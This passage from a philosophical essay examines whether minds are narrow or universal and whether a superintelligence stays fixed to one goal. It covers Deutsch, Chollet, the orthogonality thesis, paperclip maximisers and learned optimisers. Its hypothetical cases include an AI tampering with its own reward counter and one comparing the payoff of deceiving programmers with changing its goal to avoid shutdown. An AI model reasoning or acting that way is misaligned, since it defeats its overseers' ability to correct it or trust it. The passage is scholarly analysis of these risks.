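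A weaker version of Hassabis's statement holds. A person could learn to carry out, step by step, any procedure that someone can write down, which no bee or beaver can do. But this requires that someone already has the procedure.

Carrying out a procedure may not amount to understanding it. In the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one commenter says they could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function with an infinite notebook and infinite time. This function grows so fast that even small inputs give numbers far too long to write out. The commenter says they still wouldn't understand the result in the sense of being able to tell themselves a story about it, and that they understand some other things without computing them.

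### Deutsch's jump to universality

That commenter was objecting to David Deutsch, who holds a stronger view than Hassabis. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. On this view, universality has no degrees, and a small change can make a system universal.

Number systems are one of Deutsch's examples. Roman numerals need new symbols, or longer and longer strings of old ones, as numbers get larger. In the positional notation we use today, a digit's value depends on its position, and ten symbols are enough to write every whole number. The people who introduced this notation may only have wanted a tidier way to do sums, but they produced a system with no upper limit. Deutsch thinks something similar happened once in the evolution of the human mind.

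Deutsch does not think animals have general intelligence. In an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School, he cites Richard Byrne's research on gorillas, which learn useful behaviours from one another without understanding their purpose. He denies that believing in a difference in kind between ape and human cognition requires believing in a supernatural soul. He places existing AI in the same category as apes. Clifford Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises a talk in which Deutsch said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that as computer programs the two are opposites.

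Of the writers discussed so far, Deutsch gives the most support to the idea that narrow and universal minds differ in kind, but he puts humans on the universal side. In his view, a superintelligence would be a person who thinks faster and remembers more. Humans could make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper, so they could eventually understand anything it understood.

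*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog post, accuses Deutsch of a category mistake. It compares his view to saying that all Turing-complete computers are equally capable, when real ones differ in speed and memory and none achieves the ideal. This is a little unfair, because explaining is more than computing. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion points out that Deutsch would hardly need his argument if he thought they were the same. He can answer that a Turing-complete laptop lacks the program that creates explanations, so the laptop doesn't refute him.

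The objection about finite minds is harder to answer, and his own example of numerals illustrates it. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display uses positional notation, which is universal, but it can't show any number above 99,999,999. A sixteen-digit display only raises the limit. The jump to universality happened in the system of notation, and the devices that use it still differ by degree in how large a number they can show. Similarly, humans may have a way of thinking that has no limit in principle, but brains that can follow it only so far. If an explanation has too many parts to hold in mind together, a person's limited memory also limits what they can understand.

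Deutsch defends the claim that human intelligence is general by arguing that people could add memory and processing power to themselves. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* replies that this changes the subject, because a radically augmented human would have a different kind of intelligence. The reply is only partly convincing. Someone who uses a notebook is clearly still human, and it's hard to say which further addition would change that. But the original person may not be able to understand what their augmented self understands. Similarly, a physicist couldn't explain semiconductors to her five-year-old self, even though the child could learn to carry out any single step of the calculation.

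François Chollet, whose work on measuring intelligence contains the remark about chess and generality, disagrees. He accepts that people become more general by working together over time and using external tools, but he considers the gain incremental and says it still falls short of universality.

Neither side has a decisive test. Nobody has shown that there is a particular phenomenon humans could never explain, but if human understanding has limits, humans might have trouble recognising what lies beyond them.

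### Signs of specialisation in human thinking

Humans' actual abilities are uneven in ways that suggest a specialised design, whatever they could do in principle. One reason is the brain's focus on the human senses, which led Legg and Hutter to doubt that a person would score very high on their measure of intelligence.

The format of a problem can matter as much as its content. A person recognises a friend in a photograph at a glance, but not from a printed list of the photograph's million brightness values, even though the information is identical. A computer receives the photograph as numbers to begin with.

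Chollet gives an example where only the goal changes. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest route through a set of points. On a map with few points, people find nearly optimal routes very quickly, probably because the problem resembles ordinary navigation. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, performance fell sharply, and people did worse than one of the simplest possible rules, which is to keep going to the farthest remaining point. People are also good at shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, but they do less well in three and can hardly solve them at all in four.

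Chollet compares the human mind to the human body. Bodies that evolved for running on the savanna can also climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball, which is far more than evolution selected them for. They would still fail almost everywhere in the universe, from the surface of Venus to interstellar space. He therefore calls human abilities general only "in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues call this phrase a contradiction in terms.

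Calling human intelligence both specialised and general is a contradiction only if "general" has to mean "unlimited". The word is often used more loosely, as in a general hospital, which treats many conditions but only in humans. Chollet's comparison adds the point that evolution can produce abilities much wider than the problems that shaped them, because it favours adaptability. A mind that evolved to solve a specific set of problems can therefore still be useful for many others.

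### Measuring how fast a mind learns

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that if humans are poor at so many tasks, their strength must be in how they learn new ones. They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It doesn't have to be good at all of them already. The measure is how quickly it acquires new skills.

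They arrived at this by sorting existing definitions of AGI in two ways: whether a system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and whether the tasks include everything, everything important, or only what humans do. They think definitions that require doing everything are not feasible, and that those limited to human tasks are not really general. Under a definition such as "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", testers have to check an ever-growing list of tasks. Testers can avoid this by measuring how fast a system learns a sample of new tasks.

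Ranking learners by speed requires a target skill level and a unit of measurement. Suppose one learner reaches amateur level at a new game in 1 hour and expert level in 100, while another reaches amateur level in 5 hours and expert level in 20. The first is faster only if the target is amateur level. Similarly, a program that plays a million games overnight learns quickly when measured in hours but slowly when measured in games. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful, and suggest that economic value or social agreement might decide it.

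A system that met this definition, and so could learn to beat humans at anything they do, would satisfy many people's idea of general intelligence, whatever specialised parts it contained. The disagreement with Hassabis is smaller here than it sounds, because he also defined generality by what a system can learn. LeCun later made a similar point. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he wrote that real intelligence shows when one solves new problems without prior training, and quoted a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know."

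Chollet's measure is more precise about what counts as fast. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it started with, how much experience it had and how much the tasks required it to generalise. He counts all of these because designers can make a system skilled without making it intelligent, either by writing the solution into the program, as Deep Blue's team did, or by supplying enormous amounts of training data.

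His example of the latter is OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, though only in a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When the public could play against it, players well below champion level found within days how to beat it reliably.

To measure how much a task requires generalising, Chollet uses Kolmogorov complexity, K. He compares the shortest program that does well enough on the real test (S) with the shortest program that would have been optimal in training (T):

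generalisation difficulty = K(S | T) / K(S),

where K(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it gets T for free. If S takes 1,000 bits from scratch and 400 bits given T, the difficulty is 0.4. If the training solution already works on the test, the difficulty is 0, and success shows no ability to generalise.

A system's score on a task is roughly this difficulty divided by the sum of its prior knowledge and its experience, each on a comparable scale. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.4. The first had prior knowledge of 0.1 and experience of 0.1, so it scores 2. The second had 0.5 and 0.3, so it scores 0.5, which makes the first four times as efficient. The full measure also averages over tasks and ways of training, adjusts the difficulty for what the designers built in, and weights each task by its value. Nobody can compute it exactly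 because it depends on K.

By this standard Kasparov would look better than Deep Blue even at chess, since he reached a similar level with far less built in for the game. Legg and Hutter's measure also favours fast learners, though less directly, because an agent that learns slowly misses reward while it learns.

Chollet wants to test AI against the range of things humans do, because the value of any other range is subjective and people would hardly recognise intelligence that had nothing in common with their own. Goldfeder and colleagues reject this because it would leave out useful tasks that humans can't do. Both measures therefore describe how general a mind is over a chosen range of tasks.

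### Minds that don't fit on one scale

Kelly denies that any mind, human or artificial, is general-purpose. He pictures a space of all possible minds, with the human kind in a corner and no general-purpose position at the centre. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. He argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything is like a Swiss army knife, fairly good at many things and best at none. He predicts that no single AI will outperform humans at everything they do.

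Trade-offs do not support his prediction. They imply that a generalist will lose to a specialist with the same resources, but a human is not the best possible specialist at anything on the list. A machine with much more computing power could be worse than a dedicated system at every task and still be better than a human at all of them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who also reject a single scale, describe AI as "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that people don't expect, sometimes within one domain. They contrast it with familiar intelligence, which resembles our own in how it behaves or how it works internally. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", such as chatbots that far exceed humans in some ways but have had trouble with tasks as basic as counting.

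Image classifiers illustrate why strange errors are hard to interpret. Changes to a picture too small for people to see can make a classifier give it an absurd label. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the data that humans can't see, though critics had taken the errors as proof that such systems understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody regards as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. They conclude that neither one bizarre failure nor a high score on an IQ test shows whether a system has general intelligence.

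The same caution applies to Carlsen, who is far worse than a machine at chess, because skill at chess is only one of the many dimensions on which minds differ.

Some comparisons between minds still hold without a single scale. If one mind is at least as good as another at every task, it ranks at least as high however one weights the tasks. Real minds rarely differ so neatly, since even a bee can do things a human can't. But one would have to give nearly all the weight to the tasks bees do better to rank a bee as more general than a human, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say chess machines are narrow compared with us on almost any plausible measure.

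This is close to how Chen, Belkin and colleagues use the word in a 2026 comment in *Nature*, which argues that AI has already reached human-level intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that we can recognise clear cases "without needing exact boundaries". Humans clearly have general intelligence, while a pocket calculator clearly doesn't, however well it calculates. Erika Johnson, who summarises the comment for the University of California, explains that Chen and colleagues don't require universal mastery, because no individual can do every cognitive task.

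### Which generality humans have

In this everyday sense, Hassabis is right that humans are general. They learn a far wider range of tasks than any other animal or chess machine and, according to LeCun's own paper, can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". LeCun is also right that this range is a small and uneven part of what is possible, so humans are not universal in Legg and Hutter's sense. The Turing-machine argument shows that a person with enough paper can carry out any method someone writes down. Deutsch's further claim, that humans could eventually grasp any explanation, remains unproven.

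The claim that narrow minds are fixed to one form of optimisation faces a problem whether humans are specialised or general. If humans are specialised, as LeCun says, then a specialised mind can learn chess, chemistry and plumbing, and can follow a new procedure that nobody built into it. If they are general, then a mind can be neither narrow nor universal, and the claim doesn't account for human minds.

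## Whether a mind is fixed to one goal

Humans can change their goals as well as their skills. A chess player can give up the game and become a doctor, but Deep Blue could only pursue a good result at chess. If "one form of optimisation" means one goal, the claim is that a narrow mind can pursue only the goal its makers gave it, while a universal superintelligence could pursue any goal.

### Reward as a goal

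The theory of universal intelligence gives little support to this version of the claim. The agents that Legg and Hutter describe always pursue reward, but an environment can attach the reward to anything, so agents with this one fixed goal can end up pursuing very different things.

Suppose AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each chess game it wins and 0 for each game it loses, and has learned to win. If the environment began to reward losses instead, AIXI with a sensible prior should learn this and start losing on purpose, without any change to its equation. Engineers would have to change how Deep Blue scores positions to get the same result.

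This flexibility makes an agent harder to test. Legg and Hutter point out that when researchers use treats to test an animal, they can't easily separate its ability to solve the task from its ability to learn what the task is. An agent that scores badly at first may be unable to do the task, or may not yet have learned what earns the reward.

An AI can also increase its reward without advancing the goal that the reward was meant to represent. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, describe an AI that records its progress as a number in its own memory, then finds that it can raise the number directly. They think its designers were mistaken about its goal, which was always to raise the number. Similarly, AIXI would stop playing chess if it found a surer source of reward.

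AIXI is universally competent but has a fixed goal. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) note in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that AIXI and similar systems cannot revise their reward functions. A more intelligent system of this kind gets more reward in more environments, but it does not assess whether reward is worth having.

### Deutsch on choosing motivations

David Deutsch thinks that a mind ruled by rewards could not be a general intelligence at all. The argument Deutsch makes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) has roughly four steps:

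1. A narrow program searches for a way to reach an objective that its designers chose.
2. A general intelligence creates knowledge by guessing explanations and criticising them, and none of its ideas is exempt from criticism.
3. Objectives are ideas too, so a general intelligence creates and revises them as it thinks.
4. A program that cannot revise its objective is therefore not a general intelligence.

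Deutsch's example of a narrow program is the chess engine. Since Alan Turing's first design in 1948, chess engines have searched a tree of possible continuations for one that leads to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. Deutsch says that every improvement has come from confining the search more closely to the promising branches. A general intelligence could also learn to win, but it could decide in mid-game to play the most interesting move instead of the best one, or invent a new game. A chess program can't have such ideas, and he calls this disability "the very means by which it plays chess".

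The second and third steps come from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows through conjecture and criticism. Deutsch adds that "objectives are ideas like any others". In his essay on the Oxford Martin School website, he argues that a program whose thinking can't violate preset constraints lacks creativity, which he considers the defining attribute of a person. According to Siskin's summary of his talk, he also regards trying to shackle an AGI's thinking as slavery. That moral objection would be a reason not to build a general mind with a locked goal, but it doesn't show that building one is impossible.

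The argument treats two limits as one. The first is on which ideas a program can consider, and the second is on which standard it uses to judge them. A chess engine has both limits, but AIXI has only the second, because it considers every computable explanation of what it sees but always judges its plans by expected reward. Deutsch could answer that AIXI never creates an explanation, since its prior already contains them all, and that no real machine could work this way. But he would still need to show that a machine that does create explanations must be able to revise its final goal.

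Deutsch finds some evidence in prehistory. He says that for hundreds of thousands of years people could innovate but hardly ever did, because their cultures trained them to seek only the rewards of conformity and avoid punishment. They had in effect "been reduced to AIs". He concludes that restricting a mind's creativity to one goal makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, so it would stagnate before it could do anything as drastic as turning the planet into paperclips.

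Even if this account of prehistory is right, it's a poor guide to minds with a single goal. The cultures it describes punished novelty itself. A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have good reason to look for new ideas in metallurgy, finance and physics, as long as they helped it make more.

In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him the machine was a general intelligence. But a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could also pass this test. It might work on quantum gravity because it expected new physics to help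 it make paperclips, and it could truthfully give that as its reason.

### The orthogonality thesis and the paperclip maximiser

The main opposing view is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding effective means to an end. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a step towards something else. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the thesis as the claim that training an AI to reason very well from ends to means doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or any other particular goal.

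The word "almost" allows for a few odd cases. Miller and colleagues, citing Bostrom, note that a superintelligent agent whose final goal was to be stupid would not remain superintelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely or that an agent will keep its goal.

The claim that a universal superintelligence could pursue any goal is ambiguous. It might mean that for almost any goal, someone could build a superintelligence that has it, or that a single superintelligence could take up any goal. The orthogonality thesis is only the first of these claims. It could be true even if every superintelligence were as fixed to its own goal as Deep Blue was to winning at chess.

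The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* traces to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) quotes his later version, in which an AI whose final goal is to maximise paperclip production converts "first the Earth and then increasingly large chunks of the observable universe" into paperclips. Such an AI would probably seek resources, protect itself and improve its own abilities, because these help with almost any goal.

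Whether this machine is fixed to one goal depends on which of three abilities one has in mind:

- **Understanding other goals.** The machine would need to know what people want in order to trade with them, persuade them or predict what they will do.
- **Pursuing other goals as means.** It could run an excellent hospital for twenty years if the profits paid for paperclip factories.
- **Adopting other goals as ends.** It would have to go on running the hospital even after this had stopped helping it make paperclips.

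Deep Blue had no representation of any goal outside chess, so it lacked all three. The paperclip maximiser has the first two to a superhuman degree, and the dispute is about whether it could also have the third. An observer might be unable to tell for years, because a machine that cares about patients and one that cares about paperclips could run the hospital in the same way for as long as it made a profit.

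*First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, a working document addressed to critical rationalists (followers of Popper and Deutsch), accepts much of Deutsch's view, including that an AGI's goals would be ideas stored in memory like any others and that many of them would change. But it argues that an agent can only judge a goal by the standards of goals it already has. For example, a student considering becoming a doctor might ask whether the job would make them happy, save lives or pay well. If someone told them to paint things orange instead, because the world would then have more orange things in it, the argument would be valid but would not persuade them.

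A paperclip maximiser would judge every proposed goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce. It could criticise its goals as freely as Deutsch likes and would usually still rank paperclips first. The document also points out that Deutsch's own belief in universal computation makes it hard to call such a mind impossible, since it would be another program. Deutsch can answer that the program could exist but would not be creative, but he hasn't established that it would lack creativity.

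The example of the student also suggests why humans revise their goals so often. The student has several goals and can drop one because it conflicts with the others. The machine has no other goal by which to judge making paperclips. If this explanation is right, the ability to revise a goal depends at least partly on how many goals a mind has, not just on its intelligence.

### Would intelligence lead to a better goal?

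Müller and Cannon think that a truly general intelligence would reflect on the goal of making paperclips and give it up. They criticise an argument that AI threatens human existence, which combines the orthogonality thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. They argue that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. A machine would need general intelligence, like ours but greater, to escape human control, whereas the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

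A human who grew up wanting only to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and change it. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that surpassed humans in nearly every respect couldn't do the same. They list four possible answers: it can't reflect on its goals, it can but wouldn't, it would reflect but never revise them, or it would revise them but not act on the revision. They find all four hard to believe, because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

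The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, and that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with. He leaves open how often it would reflect, but expects it to revise its final goal only in special circumstances. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. Because it hasn't switched yet, it still judges "better" by the number of paperclips. Switching would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

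Müller and Cannon also suggest that it is arbitrary to credit a superintelligent Go player with some thoughts but not others. People who worry about AI suppose that the machine could realise it would lose if someone turned it off, so Müller and Cannon see no reason why it couldn't also realise that killing everyone would be bad. Häggström replies that being able to consider a proposition is different from being able to conclude that it is true. He accepts that a superintelligence could consider anything humans can, but argues that greater intelligence makes it harder to accept falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then it may be false that killing everyone is bad.

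That reading of "bad" suits Häggström's argument, but he also considers others. If "bad" means "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering", the machine could recognise that killing everyone is bad and not care, because understanding a goal is different from adopting it. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) similarly distinguishes intelligence, the ability to optimise for a goal, from wisdom, the ability to ask whether the goal is worth optimising for. It concedes that the boundary is not sharp.

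Häggström sees one way intelligence alone could change an agent's goal. An objectively true morality would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover it, and knowing it would have to compel the agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three conditions, and he doubts that they all hold but doesn't rule it out. He also admits that his defence becomes somewhat circular here, because it assumes from the start that an agent can have a stable final goal.

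The same problem affects an answer Häggström gave to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why the machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström said that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips, but something like "maximise paperclips until you find a worthier goal". If goals can be redescribed this freely, one could say that no agent's final goal ever changed, including that of the chess player who became a doctor. This would be true by definition, so we couldn't use it to predict what the agent will do next.

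Following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, Häggström pictures an agent's goal as a point that moves as the agent reflects, and asks where it could come to rest. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle almost anywhere. If intelligence always leads to the true morality, it could settle in only one place. Between these two cases, there might be a few dozen resting places, and the agent's initial goal would then influence where it ends up without fully determining it.

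### What counts as a paperclip

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues against the idea that a goal can stay the same while everything else in a mind changes. The usual reasoning, which he calls the "finality argument", is that a rational agent judges every action by its final goal, and changing that goal would make it harder to achieve, so the agent will never change it. He replies that what a goal means depends on how the agent understands the world.

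He borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen. Suppose the machine has turned all the paper, and all the people who might use paperclips, into more objects shaped like paperclips. Do these objects still count as paperclips if nobody can ever use them to clip paper? If the machine decides that they don't, it will leave at least part of the world alone.

Designers could try to avoid the question by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes. Totschnig thinks this only postpones the problem, since technical terms also depend on theories. For example, the definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and a second. Chemists in the eighteenth century thought burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. If a machine had been told then to collect as much phlogiston as possible, it would have had to decide what to do when it learned that phlogiston did not exist.

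This is a good objection to the idea that designers can write down a goal once and predict the result. But it doesn't show that the machine has the freedom Deutsch describes. A machine that stops making useless paperclips because of how it understands the word "paperclip" is still trying to follow its instructions. Some goals would also need very little reinterpretation. A machine meant to produce bent steel wire would probably still find that bent steel wire exists after any plausible revolution in physics.

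Totschnig also makes the more ambitious argument that a general intelligence would understand that a goal has no authority of its own and needs the support of some value. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid according to the values it recognised, whatever the source of those values. He calls this argument incontrovertible, but it seems weaker than the one about meaning. A machine could know everything about how humans justify their goals and still choose its actions by how many paperclips they would produce. It would demand a justification for making paperclips only if it already cared about having justified goals, and the argument assumes that it does.

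Totschnig's account of today's narrow systems is more persuasive. A self-driving car can't learn about anything except road traffic, so nothing it learns could change what its goal means or make the goal seem pointless. That supports the part of the claim about narrow minds. But he points out that someone could have programmed the same car to knock over every stop sign in an area, or to burn its fuel as fast as possible. An engineer can therefore change the car's goal even though the car can't, and its skill at driving would be useful for many goals.

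### Changing a goal in order to achieve it

Even a machine that judges everything by the number of paperclips may have reason to stop caring only about paperclips. Miller and colleagues imagine such an AI, whose programmers become afraid of it and consider turning it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

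This could be rational in a hypothetical case. Suppose the AI would make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips if left alone, but if it keeps its present goal, there is an 80% chance that the programmers will turn it off before it makes any. It can then expect to make 200 tonnes. If it visibly changes its goal, they will leave it running and it will make 400 tonnes. If it only pretends to change, it will make 1,000 tonnes if the programmers are fooled, but there is a 70% chance that they will catch the deception and turn it off, so it can expect to make 300. Really changing its goal is therefore the best option by the standard of the old goal, because it produces the most paperclips on average.

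After the change, the AI cares about the programmers for their own sake, and would continue to do so even if they could no longer turn it off. Häggström gives another example in his reply to Müller and Cannon. A more powerful AI orders the paperclip maximiser to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maximiser agrees because doing so will result in more paperclips.

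Miller and colleagues give three conditions for most such cases. The agent must expect that changing its goal will serve the old goal better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its goal. Under these conditions, behaving differently while keeping the old goal is not always enough, because the other agents sometimes respond to the goal itself.

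An agent can also have reasons other than promises to change its own goals. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that has made itself hate any share below $80 will probably get $80, unless the other agent has done the same, in which case both get nothing. Similarly, an agent that wants paperclips but expects enemies could make itself detest green ones. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal.

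A series of goal changes can also end badly by the standard of the original goal, even if each change is rational when it is made. Suppose a paperclip maximiser allies itself with a thumbtack maximiser, and to build trust they agree to value the two products equally. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their current goal, the extra thumbtacks may outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The original paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips. It could have prevented this by making the first change on the condition that any later change must also be good for its original goal.

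Miller and colleagues use these cases to separate two versions of the orthogonality thesis. They accept the weak version, which says that for almost any combination of intelligence and final goal, there is some environment where an agent could have both. They reject the strong version, which says that these combinations are possible in every environment. Where many equally powerful agents compete for survival, nearly all of them might converge on the same goal, the one that best wins over or deters the others, whereas an agent far more powerful than everything around it would have no reason to change its goal.

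These results don't fit very well with the claim that minds become freer to change their goals as they become more universal. Here the most powerful agent has the least reason to change its goals, and their surroundings push the other agents to change.

### Why would a mind have a single goal at all?

The paperclip maximiser has a single final goal because Bostrom gave it one. The argument that it would preserve this goal doesn't explain how a real machine would get such a goal. Humans mostly don't have a single final goal, and a network that learns from many kinds of data and reward may end up with a loose collection of preferences that apply in different situations.

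One answer is that agents with unstable goals have a reason to make them stable. A machine with 100 metres of wire might want paperclips on even days and staples on odd days. Every morning it would melt down what it made the day before and start again. On any day, it could better achieve that day's goal by preventing the next day's change. It could also settle permanently on using 50 metres of wire for each and avoid the repeated melting. A machine that could plan ahead and alter itself would probably do one or the other.

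This argument only works if each day's goal concerns the future as well as the present, and if the goals compete for the same resources, such as wire. Someone who cares about winning at the chess club and about their children at home doesn't need to merge the two into a single formula. The argument also doesn't establish which goal would become fixed, so a superintelligence might end up with one that its makers never gave it.

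A machine with a fixed goal can also change its behaviour a great deal. Engineers could build a machine that is unsure what people want and treats their words and actions as evidence. It might make tea on Monday and stop on Tuesday after learning that nobody liked it. Its final goal, to do what people want, would be the same on both days, much as AIXI's goal stays the same when the environment begins to reward something else. Retraining, by contrast, can change what a network pursues, whether or not the change serves its old goal.

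In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models. Living things have goals of their own because they must keep themselves alive, he says, while a language model gets its goals from its users' prompts. He also says that a model picks up human values from human text, and that these values help it focus on what is relevant. Without them it would run into the frame problem, in which a real situation has too many possible outcomes for any machine to evaluate. He concludes that nobody could compute a realistic utility function, the formula that gives every outcome a value, and that the paperclip scenario therefore fails.

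The frame problem affects the choice of means more than the choice of an end. If a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and no machine can examine them all. Deep Blue couldn't search the whole tree of chess either, but it beat Kasparov with a rough evaluation of positions. A paperclip maximiser would need similar shortcuts. It might even get them from human text, by learning what people consider relevant without adopting their goals.

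In a related objection, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the assumption that a superintelligence would understand morality and human instructions so poorly that someone would have to give it a crude goal to follow literally. It reports that an AI system, when asked what a superintelligent computer would do if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, replied that its goal would be to save lives and "not to create unnecessary harm". The paper accepts that goals may still generalise wrongly to some degree in new environments.

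The reply is good evidence that AI systems can understand what people mean by such a request, which machines in older stories were often too literal-minded to do. It is much weaker evidence of how a system would act, because a machine whose only goal was a fast cure could give the same answer if it expected people to prefer it.

Heylighen's point about prompts is more useful for testing the claim. A user can ask a language model to defend a proposal and then to find its faults, and the model will do both without an engineer changing anything. Such a system is far from universal, but it can take on a wider range of tasks and aims than Deep Blue could. It may still have lasting preferences of its own, since training could leave it with a tendency, such as pleasing whoever is asking, that shapes its answers to every prompt.

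## Whether a specialised system uses only one method

If "one form of optimisation" means one method, the claim is that a narrow system uses a single internal procedure for everything it does, while a universal mind could use any procedure. A language model that defends a proposal and then finds its faults has taken on two aims, but its answers don't show whether it used the same procedure for both.

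Deep Blue is a counterexample of sorts, because it combined search with a book of openings and a database of endgames. But its designers put those methods in by hand. Neural networks trained for a single task are a better test, because nobody chose their methods. It takes experiments to find out what they are.

### The same behaviour from different methods

These experiments have to look inside the network, because two systems can behave identically and work quite differently. Leike and Hutter proved a general result that implies this (their Theorem 11). The finite table that comes close to AIXI's score is one case of it, but a table of choices for the first k turns can copy any other policy in the same way. The copy and the original expect the same rewards for k turns, so in every environment

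|V(copy) − V(original)| ≤ Γₖ₊₁ / Γ₁,

where V is the discounted average reward and Γₖ is the total weight that the discounting gives to turn k and all later turns. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as k grows. For any Legg-Hutter score that some policy achieves, there are therefore computable policies with scores as close to it as one likes.

At a discount of 0.95 per turn, the right-hand side is 0.95ᵏ, which falls below 0.01 at k = 90. If the environment can respond in only two ways each turn, the table needs 2⁹⁰ − 1 entries, or about 10²⁷. Nobody could build it, but it would make the same choices as the original for 90 turns without any of the reasoning. A bigger table could copy Deep Blue without searching, for any chosen number of moves.

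The theorem is only about a system's choices, but in practice its memory and running time also give some clues about its method. A chess network with 109 million parameters is far too small to store a move for every position, so it can't be a complete lookup table. It could still be searching, applying thousands of rules of thumb, or doing some of both.

Knowing the domain doesn't settle the method either. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, describes how programs for the same kind of game came to work in very different ways. For decades they used minimax, which tries every move as far ahead as it can and assumes the opponent will make the best reply. In 2006, Monte Carlo tree search replaced this in Go with random sampling and averages, and played much better. Suppose a move allows three replies, after which the player's chances of winning are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Minimax values the move at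 0.1, while an average over equally many samples of each reply gives 0.63. (The average falls as the program samples the opponent's strong reply more often.)

### The method that builds and the method that runs

A trained system involves at least two methods, the one that built it and the one it runs. Gradient descent sets a chess network's weights during training, but it doesn't choose moves afterwards. Evolution built the human brain through mutation and selection, but people don't use either to plan a train journey. A single training method can therefore produce a system that uses several methods, or different systems that each use one.

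In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well by an objective represented inside the system. If training produces such a system, they call it a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser, and call the training procedure the base optimiser.

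This definition is stricter than Yudkowsky's, which doesn't specify how a system must steer events. A table of excellent chess moves steers games towards victory without searching for anything. In 2019, learned optimisers were mostly a theoretical possibility. Since then, researchers have looked for them in game-playing networks, where they know what a plan should look like.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

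Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. It is a 15-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It keeps separate internal values for each of the 64 squares and passes information between them. After a single pass, it gives a probability for every legal move. Even without search, it reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

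To find out whether the network uses information about future moves, Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move, which Jenner and colleagues call the third move because they count each side's turn as a move.

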